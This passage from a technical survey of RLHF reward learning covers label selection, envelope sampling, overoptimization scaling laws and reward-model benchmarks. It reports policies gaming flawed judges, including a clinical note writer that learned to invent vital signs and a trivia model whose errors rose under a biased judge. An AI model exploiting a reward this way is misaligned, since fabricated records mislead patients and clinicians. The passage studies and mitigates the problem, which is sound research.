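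In the paper's simulation, greedy collection did much better than this bound. Well before round 100, the action that the reward model scored highest out of six was almost always the best one for β = 1, 2 and 3. However, the reference policy gave each action probability 1/6, so good actions were never rare. The simulated problem was also selected so that the best action led by at least 0.27 for every prompt, although the class of fitted rewards included the function that scores all actions equally, which violates the margin condition. The simulation suggests that greedy collection can work outside the theorem's conditions when coverage is good, but it doesn't test the case for which Xie and colleagues designed their bonus.

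### Choosing prompts and labelers

Labels also differ in how much they reveal. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose which comparison to label and which person should label it. Their model extends Bradley–Terry with a *rationality* parameter κ, which depends on both the labeler and the topic. If one response's true reward is higher by d, the labeler prefers it with probability

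P = 1 / (1 + e^{−κd})

When d = 1, a labeler with κ = 2 chooses the better response 88 percent of the time, and one with κ = 0.5 chooses it 62 percent. A lawyer might have a high κ for legal questions and a low one for music.

With linear rewards, a comparison whose responses differ in their features by z adds κ²·P(1 − P)·zzᵀ to an information matrix G. *D-optimal design* selects labels to make the determinant of G as large as possible, which makes the joint uncertainty about all the weights as small as possible. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by

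1 + κ² · P(1 − P) · zᵀG⁻¹z

so the algorithm can score every pair of comparison and labeler by this factor and choose the highest.

This favors comparisons that test neglected features. In the four-action problem where Zhu and colleagues' greedy policy failed, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons contains only one that tests the first weight. A second such comparison by the same labeler would double the determinant, while another copy of the common comparison would raise it by only 0.01 percent.

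A less rational labeler can give more informative labels. When d = 1, a label from the person with κ = 2 carries about seven times as much information as one from the person with κ = 0.5, but when d = 4, it carries only about a twentieth as much. At d = 4, the more rational person almost always prefers the better response, so their labels give little information about how much better it is. The other person occasionally prefers the worse response, and how often they do so indicates the size of the difference.

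Liu and colleagues then choose a policy pessimistically and prove that its regret falls as 1/√T with T labels, up to logarithmic factors. The main theory assumes the developer knows every labeler's κ for each topic. If not, the developer can estimate them from earlier labels. In experiments on several datasets of human and AI preferences, the method improved both the reward estimates and the responses that best-of-N selection chose.

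Active selection can use a labeling budget well, but it can only choose from the comparisons it is given. If no response in the pool has a particular feature, the labels can't be used to estimate that feature's weight, whichever comparisons and labelers are chosen.

### Labeling what optimization might produce

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose *envelope sampling*, a method for choosing the *query distribution* q from which responses are drawn for labeling. The developer has a limited number of expert labels to correct a judge before the final optimization. Regret then depends on how well q covers the policies that training might produce.

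Suppose the developer considers a set 𝓕 of rewards possible, and let π_f be the policy that results from optimizing reward f. The *envelope* gives each response the highest probability that any of these policies gives it, divided by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one:

q*(y) = max_{f∈𝓕} π_f(y) / Z, with Z = Σ_y max_{f∈𝓕} π_f(y)

By the minimax theorem, which goes back to Yuri Shtarkov's work on data compression, no query distribution has a smaller worst-case density ratio than q*, whose worst-case ratio is Z. For any q, the largest value of max_f π_f(y)/q(y) over responses y is at least its average under q, which is Z. For q*, the ratio equals Z for every response, so q* achieves this lower bound.

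Suppose there are three responses and two possible rewards, which lead to policies with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The highest probabilities for the three responses are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.8, so Z = 1.7 and q* is about (0.47, 0.06, 0.47). Neither policy's density ratio to q* exceeds 1.7. If the labels came from the first policy instead, the second policy's density ratio for the third response would be 8. For a single prompt, Z equals Xie and colleagues' C_cov, calculated for the policies that the rewards in 𝓕 would produce.

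The developer doesn't know which rewards are possible, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that both the true reward and the corrected judge are close to the current judge R̂. Two limits define closeness. The difference from R̂ must have a variance of at most M² under the policy π_R̂ trained on the current judge, and it must vary by at most S across responses. Writing p for π_R̂(y), the highest probability of a response is then

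p / ( p + (1 − p)·e^{−βσ} ), with σ = min( M/√(p(1 − p)), S )

The envelope depends only on p, so the developer can calculate it without knowing the true reward. With βS = 5 and M at least S/2, it is 0.99 for a response with p = 0.5 and 0.13 for one with p = 0.001. The first response is 500 times as likely as the second under π_R̂ but less than 8 times as likely under the envelope.

One way to sample from the envelope is to draw responses from π_R̂ and reject many of the common ones. Another is to train a policy on R̂ plus a bonus for responses that π_R̂ rarely gives, which resembles an exploration bonus. Rejection can require a very large number of draws. In one simulation with only five possible outputs, it would have needed about 240,000 for each accepted sample. Training on the bonus avoided this problem in small settings, but Dandapanthula and colleagues have not yet shown that it works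 at scale for language models.

#### How many labels does it save?

In the model with K rare bad outputs, the reference policy produces bad outputs with total probability ε, and each label again corrects one output. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove three results, each holding with probability at least 1 − δ when β is large enough:

| Source of labels | Number of labels n | Result |
|---|---|---|
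| Reference policy | n ≤ (K/2ε)·log(K/(8·log(1/δ))) | Failure persists |
| Envelope | n ≥ 2(K + 1)·log(K/δ) | All bad outputs corrected |
| Any fixed distribution | n ≤ (K/2)·log(K/(8·log(1/δ))) | Failure persists |

With K = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, sampling from the reference policy still fails at about 187,000 labels, while about 19,800 envelope labels are enough. No fixed distribution succeeds with fewer than about 1,870 labels. Failure here means that at least 12 bad outputs remain uncorrected, and these make up at least 73 percent of the policy's output when γ = 0.5 and β = 20.

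These figures understate the difference. With the same γ and β, the envelope is almost uniform over the 1,001 outputs, so labeling about 10,000 samples from it gives a 95 percent chance of finding every bad output. Sampling from the reference policy instead would take about 990,000 labels, roughly 1/ε times as many.

But labeling samples from π_R̂, as iterated reward learning does, would also take only about 10,000 labels here, because the judge overrates all the bad outputs equally and π_R̂ therefore already spreads its output evenly over them. Relabeling after each round, as in the first table, takes about 3,000 labels. This procedure changes the distribution between rounds, so the theorem's lower limit for any single distribution doesn't apply to it.

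The envelope gives rare outputs extra weight, which helps when the judge's errors differ in size. In the simulation with bad outputs scored at 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, envelope labels brought regret below 0.2 within 64 labels, while a single round of labels on π_R̂'s output left it above 3.4.

#### Two experiments

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on clinical notes. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and a larger model judged how completely each note covered nine required elements. The judge rewarded notes that listed vital signs, even invented ones. It gave 18 out of 18 points to a note that invented a blood pressure of 120/80 and values for four other vital signs, when the doctor had said only that the vital signs looked normal.

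A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, labeled eight notes in place of physicians. Another model used these labels to rewrite the judge's instructions, and the researchers then trained the note writer against the corrected judge. The table shows the results after 128 training updates, averaged over three runs.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reviewer (0–1) |
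|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels from the original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The two trained models differed in quality by 0.095 (95 percent interval 0.049 to 0.150). Only 1.6 percent of the original model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a sample of eight would include one such note or more only about 12 percent of the time. Accordingly, the instructions rewritten using envelope labels gave the lowest score to any invented vital sign, while those rewritten using the original model's notes only capped or reduced the score.

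Labeling the optimized policy's notes worked about as well as labeling the envelope's. After 64 updates, 1 of 192 notes had severe fabrications with the policy's labels, compared with 4 with the envelope's and 29 with the original model. The two methods shared 17 of their 24 labeled notes, so this experiment mainly supports labeling what optimization produces and provides little evidence about the envelope's extra weighting.

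The second experiment used the earlier trivia questions, on which optimizing against a biased judge had raised the error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 percent. Correcting the judge with 256 labels lowered the error rate to 33.5 percent when the labeled answers came from the original model, 4.8 percent when they came from the optimized policy, and 2.1 percent when they came from the envelope. Finding all 116 answers to label took about 450 draws from the envelope and 1,055 from the optimized policy, but more than 14,000 from the original model.

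In this case the envelope did better than the optimized policy, but the experiment was unusually clean because each question had only two possible answers and the labels were always correct.

The method's guarantee assumes that the true reward is close to the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues say this typically cannot be verified. They suggest setting M near the root-mean-square gap between the judge and the true reward under π_R̂, but measuring that gap requires expert labels. If the judge is further from the true reward than the chosen limits allow, the envelope may give too little weight to the responses that matter.

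### Costs and mistaken labels

Each round of iterated reward learning requires new human labels and another training run. Envelope sampling is meant to reduce this to one batch of labels, but the developer must first optimize against the uncorrected judge to learn where labels are needed.

For text, that first optimization can be fairly safe, since labelers can read a response before any user sees it. But a hospital can't observe an untested treatment's effect without giving it to a patient. Optimism makes this problem worse because it favors actions with uncertain rewards. The bounded-regret theorem for greedy collection doesn't account for this risk, since it leaves out the responses the learner tries while collecting labels. The developer may have to limit exploration to actions that experts consider safe, which also limits what the developer can learn from the new labels.

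New labels help only if the labelers can judge the new responses. Random mistakes average out over repeated labels, but consistent ones don't. Suppose labelers always mistake 10 of the 1,000 bad outputs for good ones, so the reward model keeps scoring them 0.5. At β = 20, those ten make up 69 percent of the optimized policy's output even after the developer has labeled everything, and more rounds of labeling would only repeat the mistake.

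Xie and colleagues are hopeful about this because checking a proof or a program is often easier than writing one. But that only helps if the labeler checks the output. A labeler who reads the note without comparing it with the transcript would find an invented blood pressure of 120/80 plausible, and a policy trained on those labels would learn to invent more.

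## How well does a reward model's test accuracy predict the policy it produces?

Before optimizing a policy against a reward model, developers usually check the reward model on comparisons it did not train on. *Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. In experiments, more accurate reward models tend to produce better policies. But optimizing against one of two reward models with nearly equal accuracy can make a policy much worse, even when the other improves it.

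In the earlier example with three outputs, the reward model gives its highest score to the rarest one, which is also the worst. When two random outputs differ, the model ranks them correctly 92 percent of the time, but strong optimization against it produces a policy that chooses the worst output, with a regret of 0.5.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers mostly use reward models when nobody knows the true reward. They therefore judge a reward model indirectly, by training a policy on it and evaluating the policy's outputs. This is expensive, and the result depends on the training algorithm and the amount of training. The evaluation also relies on human approval, so it can repeat the mistakes in the training labels. Many researchers avoid these problems by using a large "gold" reward model in place of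 people. They can then compute the true reward of any output, but they learn nothing about errors peculiar to human labelers.

### True reward peaks and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" model from the InstructGPT project as the source of true reward. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a policy against each trained reward model, using PPO or best-of-N selection. The trained model's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell.

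Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The gain in gold score closely followed

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b·d)

PPO: gain = d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. If these formulas hold far enough, best-of-N reaches its peak at a quarter of the KL divergence at which it has lost all its gains, and PPO at about 14 percent. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

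Larger reward models and more comparisons both gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, reward models of every size did little better than chance. At N = 1,000, reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons gave similar gold scores, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more data. This suggests that test performance predicts robustness to optimization, although the paper calls the evidence weak.

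The pattern also appears in methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. Their theory treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K from the reference policy then gains at most

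σ · √( 2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) )

where p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m normal draws is only about σ·√(2·log m) above average. With p = 1, raising M from 600 to 300,000 raises this limit by only 37 percent. The formula also suggests letting K grow with log(pM), since further optimization can add no gain but can still exploit errors.

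A gold model with 70 billion parameters labeled up to 300,000 comparisons for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0 percent for log M and 57 percent for M itself. The peak score therefore clearly grows much more slowly than M, but the first two percentages alone are too close to show whether √(log M) or log M fits better. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the effect of more labels can't be separated from the effect of more varied prompts. They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses by exp(βR̂), but did not train a policy or use human labels.

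### Rewards that fail to train a new policy

When a policy and its reward model train together, the policy's success is weak evidence that the reward model is accurate on behavior the policy doesn't produce. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model learned alongside the original policy (the *sampler*) and using it to train a new policy (the *relearner*) from scratch. Ibarz and colleagues had applied the same test to Atari games, but had not studied what makes the relearner more or less likely to fail.

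In an experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the sampler trained between rounds of labeling, so that its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. They kept the number of comparisons fixed. More training produced better samplers but worse relearners. A developer who checked only the sampler would therefore have preferred the reward models that were worst for training a new policy.

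McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the comparisons explain this result. A sampler trained for 8 million steps produced mostly good runs, so the labels contained little information about the difference between bad and mediocre runs. A new policy needs to learn that difference because it starts by acting at random. With 1 million steps of sampler training, the comparisons covered the range of run quality more evenly. In a simpler environment, however, longer sampler training caused no clear increase in failures.

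That simpler environment had two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. Samplers seldom visited the outer room, where single reward networks sometimes gave false high scores. About half the relearners did worse than their samplers, and some earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks removed these failures because it reduced the false high scores. The averaging had almost no effect on the samplers, so testing the samplers would not have revealed its benefit.

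Retraining succeeds more often in some settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected reward functions for simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. New policies trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in all three. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for many more steps than the researchers had used while correcting the reward. Retraining therefore tests a reward only for the amount of optimization applied, and more optimization may still produce a worse policy.

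### How closely do benchmark scores track results?

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark, then optimized Llama-3-8B against the learned reward using best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty. Their outcome measure was the policy's gain in gold score divided by the gain from optimizing directly against the gold model.

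The table gives rank correlations between accuracy and this outcome, where 1 means that accuracy orders the policies perfectly.

| Test pairs | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench pairs | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Responses from the initial policy | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Code prompts, for results on code | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Math prompts, for results on math | 0.61 | 0.15 |

Accuracy predicted the results of best-of-N better than those of PPO, which moves the policy further from its starting point. Under PPO, the correlation also weakened as Wen and colleagues reworded more of the test prompts. Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two strengthened the correlation slightly. Policies from reward models with similar accuracy could still differ greatly. The 90 combinations came from only ten reward models with a common origin, so the correlations are less certain than they would be with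 90 independent combinations.

The researchers also calculated what accuracy would imply if the learned score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Under that assumption, the share of a rise in score that is real improvement equals

sin²( π · (accuracy − 1/2) )

with π here the number 3.14. An accuracy of 65 percent gives a share of 0.21, 75 percent gives 0.5, and 90 percent gives 0.90. In the experiments, some reward models departed from this curve. With one gold model the true reward hardly fell under optimization, while with another it fell for nearly every learned reward, at similar levels of accuracy.

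#### Results with human judges

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had people judge the trained policies. Nine public reward models each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each model's scores to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on these nine policies and three models without this training.

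The reward model's size was a poor predictor of the policy's rating. Training with an 8-billion-parameter reward model raised the rating from 1178 to 1209, while training with a 340-billion-parameter one left it at 1172, no better than before. Among these strong reward models, RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the final ratings. The researchers' own benchmark, PPE, reached a correlation of 0.77 with those ratings, and its best predictor was accuracy on human preferences.

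This result is encouraging but imprecise, because with nine reward models a correlation of 0.77 has a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures before identifying the best. Their human preference data, most of the training prompts and all the final votes came from Chatbot Arena. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that such a close match makes accuracy look more predictive than it would be elsewhere. Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may overoptimize more than DPO and so have different requirements.

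Judging each reward model by its weaker categories of prompts instead of its average improved the predictions, raising the correlation to as much as 0.80. The proposed explanation is that training can exploit a weakness in any one category.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from 1,865 prompts, most of them new. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing scores 25 percent instead of 50. Scores correlated strongly with best-of-N results, but Malik and colleagues claim only that the benchmark gives a helpful signal for PPO. Performance after PPO could drop significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. They therefore warn against simply choosing the top-ranked reward model.

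Results from 2026 are also mixed. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language-model judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored similarly on three benchmarks. When each judge was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge responses for individual users, claims that its scores correlate much more strongly with best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

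### Accurate scores that differ too little

A policy can also perform badly because training hardly changes it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to low *reward variance* in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Reward variance is the variance of R̂ over the responses that the current policy gives to a prompt. Policy gradient methods such as PPO make a response more likely when it scores above the policy's average. If all the common responses have almost the same score, the updates to the policy are small.

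Suppose a policy gives responses A and B equally often and C almost never, and two reward models score them as follows:

| Response | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 1.01 |

Model 1 ranks every pair correctly, while Model 2 gets only one pair in three right. But the reward difference between A and B is 100 times larger under Model 2, so without a KL penalty, training raises the probability of A from 50 to 90 percent about 100 times as fast. With a limited training budget, the less accurate reward model is better. If training continued long enough, Model 2 would lead the policy to C.

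Razin and colleagues prove that as the reward variance shrinks, the time needed to raise any reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this lower bound tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a learned reward sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the learned reward had a higher variance.

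Low variance in the reward model's scores can keep the policy near its starting point even when R̂ equals R, so poor coverage can't be the cause. The policy stays there, instead of moving to overrated outputs, because its most common outputs get similar scores. The data may cover those outputs very well, and more labels wouldn't help if their true rewards are close together. The developer can train for longer or multiply the scores by a constant, but multiplying them has the same effect as raising the optimization pressure β and would also enlarge any overestimates on rare outputs.

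Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may give widely different scores to one language model's responses and nearly equal scores to another's. So no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. This might help explain why Malik and colleagues found that the model family mattered.

Accuracy also counts all wrong rankings equally, though some do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each mistake by how much it would hurt policy gradient training. In tests with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, this weighted measure usually correlated better than ordinary accuracy with the trained policy's performance, but the correlation could still be weak.

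### Testing where optimization leads

A test can be more informative if its examples resemble what the optimized policy will produce. In the earlier example with rare bad outputs, where ε = 0.01, the reward model orders 98 percent of random pairs correctly if ties count as correct, but it misorders every pair that contains one good and one bad output. At β = 20, a few comparisons between the optimized policy's outputs and the reference policy's would reveal the error.

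In Wen and colleagues' experiments, sampling test responses from the initial policy did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor than it was on the original RewardBench pairs, which came from other models. The quality of the responses mattered more. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of PPO when it was measured on pairs of a highly ranked and a middling response, and the outcome of best-of-N when it was measured on pairs of a middling and a poor one. A likely reason is that PPO moves the policy toward higher-ranked responses, where the reward model must make finer distinctions. In Dandapanthula and colleagues' clinical experiment, labeling the optimized policy's own notes also revealed that the judge was faulty.

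Frick and colleagues' benchmark includes a version of this test that takes less compute. It has 32 answers to each prompt, all from the same language model, and a program checks which are correct. The reward model picks the best of K answers as K rises from 1 to 32. On coding problems, many reward models' picks became less accurate as K grew, a clear sign of overoptimization. The curves of accuracy against K predicted the DPO results less well than plain accuracy did, but Frick and colleagues suggest the curves may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

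If new labels are unavailable, a developer can apply the earlier change of measure to the old ones, with w for the density ratio π/D:

E_π[e] ≈ (1/n) · Σ_i w_i · e_i

A few examples with large ratios then dominate the sum. As a rule of thumb, n weighted examples are equivalent to about n/(1 + χ²) examples from the new policy, where χ² is the divergence between the policy and the data. In the example above, 10,000 labels are equivalent to about 100. If an output never occurs in the test set, we can't measure the error on it by reweighting. Tang and colleagues add that we typically can't observe the squared error in their bound from comparisons, because it is measured against the true reward itself.

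Retraining a policy from scratch, as McKinney and colleagues recommend, tests the whole process and needs no density ratios. It requires a full training run, and someone must still evaluate the new policy without relying on R̂.

### Distances that bound regret

Unlike accuracy, some measures of the difference between two reward functions give a proven upper limit on the regret of a policy that is optimal for one function and judged by the other. Wen and colleagues cite two such measures, EPIC (Gleave and colleagues, 2021) and STARC (Skalse and colleagues, 2024).

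A useful distance between reward functions must ignore differences that don't affect which policy is best, such as adding a constant to all rewards or doubling them. In tasks with many steps, it should also ignore *shaping*. For example, giving a robot 5 points whenever it enters a room and subtracting 5 when it leaves or the episode ends doesn't change its total reward.

With a single prompt and one decision, the correlation ρ between R̂ and R under the data distribution D gives a simple distance of this kind. Subtract each reward's average under D and divide by its standard deviation. The mean squared difference between the two standardized rewards is then 2(1 − ρ). Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz bound to both the best policy and the learned one gives

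regret ≤ SD(R) · ( √C_{π*} + √C_{π̂} ) · √( 2(1 − ρ) )

where SD(R) is the standard deviation of the true reward under D and C_π is a policy's average density ratio.

In the example with three outputs, ρ is 0.88, SD(R) is 0.16, and the two coefficients are about 2 and 50. The bound is roughly 0.65, and the actual regret under strong optimization is 0.5. The bound is high despite the correlation of 0.88 because one coefficient is 50. If D gave the three outputs equal weight, both coefficients would be 3 and the correlation would be 0, so the test would reveal the faulty reward model before training.

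Such a guarantee therefore requires data that cover both policies. As Wen and colleagues point out, EPIC and STARC also require access to the true reward, which RLHF lacks. They are most useful in research environments where a program computes the true reward or a gold model substitutes for it.

### Predicting the policy before training it

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, try to predict the policy that a new reward would produce without training on that reward. They start from several policies that others have already trained from the same reference policy on different rewards. If policy k is the KL-regularized optimum for reward R_k, and the new reward is a weighted sum Σ c_k·R_k, the formula π ∝ π_ref·exp(βR̂) gives

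π_new ∝ π_ref · Π_k ( π_k / π_ref )^{c_k}

PoEM fits the weights c_k on a small *calibration set* of responses. It scores each response with the new reward, subtracts the average score for that prompt, and uses regression to find the combination of log(π_k/π_ref) that best matches the resulting scores. To generate text, it combines the existing policies' next-token probabilities with the same weights, which only approximates the formula for whole responses.

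In tests on math problems, the new reward combined correctness with response length. PoEM's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of that of a policy trained on this reward, and its average response length was within 15 tokens. PoEM also predicted the effect of training on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, using policies trained on five smaller reward models from the same family. The predicted policy was closer to the trained one than a second training run was. Most of the language-model experiments used a policy with only 0.6 billion parameters.

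The method can work even if the new reward isn't a weighted sum of the old ones, because policies trained on different rewards often change in similar ways. To judge when to trust a prediction, Hamidieh and colleagues calculate a *coverage score*, the share of the variation in the new scores that the regression explains on calibration responses held out from the fit. They counted a prediction as a failure if it recovered less than half of training's reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the reference policy was. Of the 23 predictions with good coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the other 27.

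Before paying for a training run, a developer could use PoEM to preview the outputs a reward model would encourage and have people judge them. But the coverage score measures the fit only on the calibration responses. If an overrated output makes up 1 in 10,000 of the responses from the calibration source, a set of 500 has a 95 percent chance of missing it. The weights and the coverage score would then be the same whether or not the reward model overrated that output. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that a new reward may lead training to exploit such rare cases despite good coverage. They have not tested whether PoEM can predict failures that don't appear in the calibration responses.
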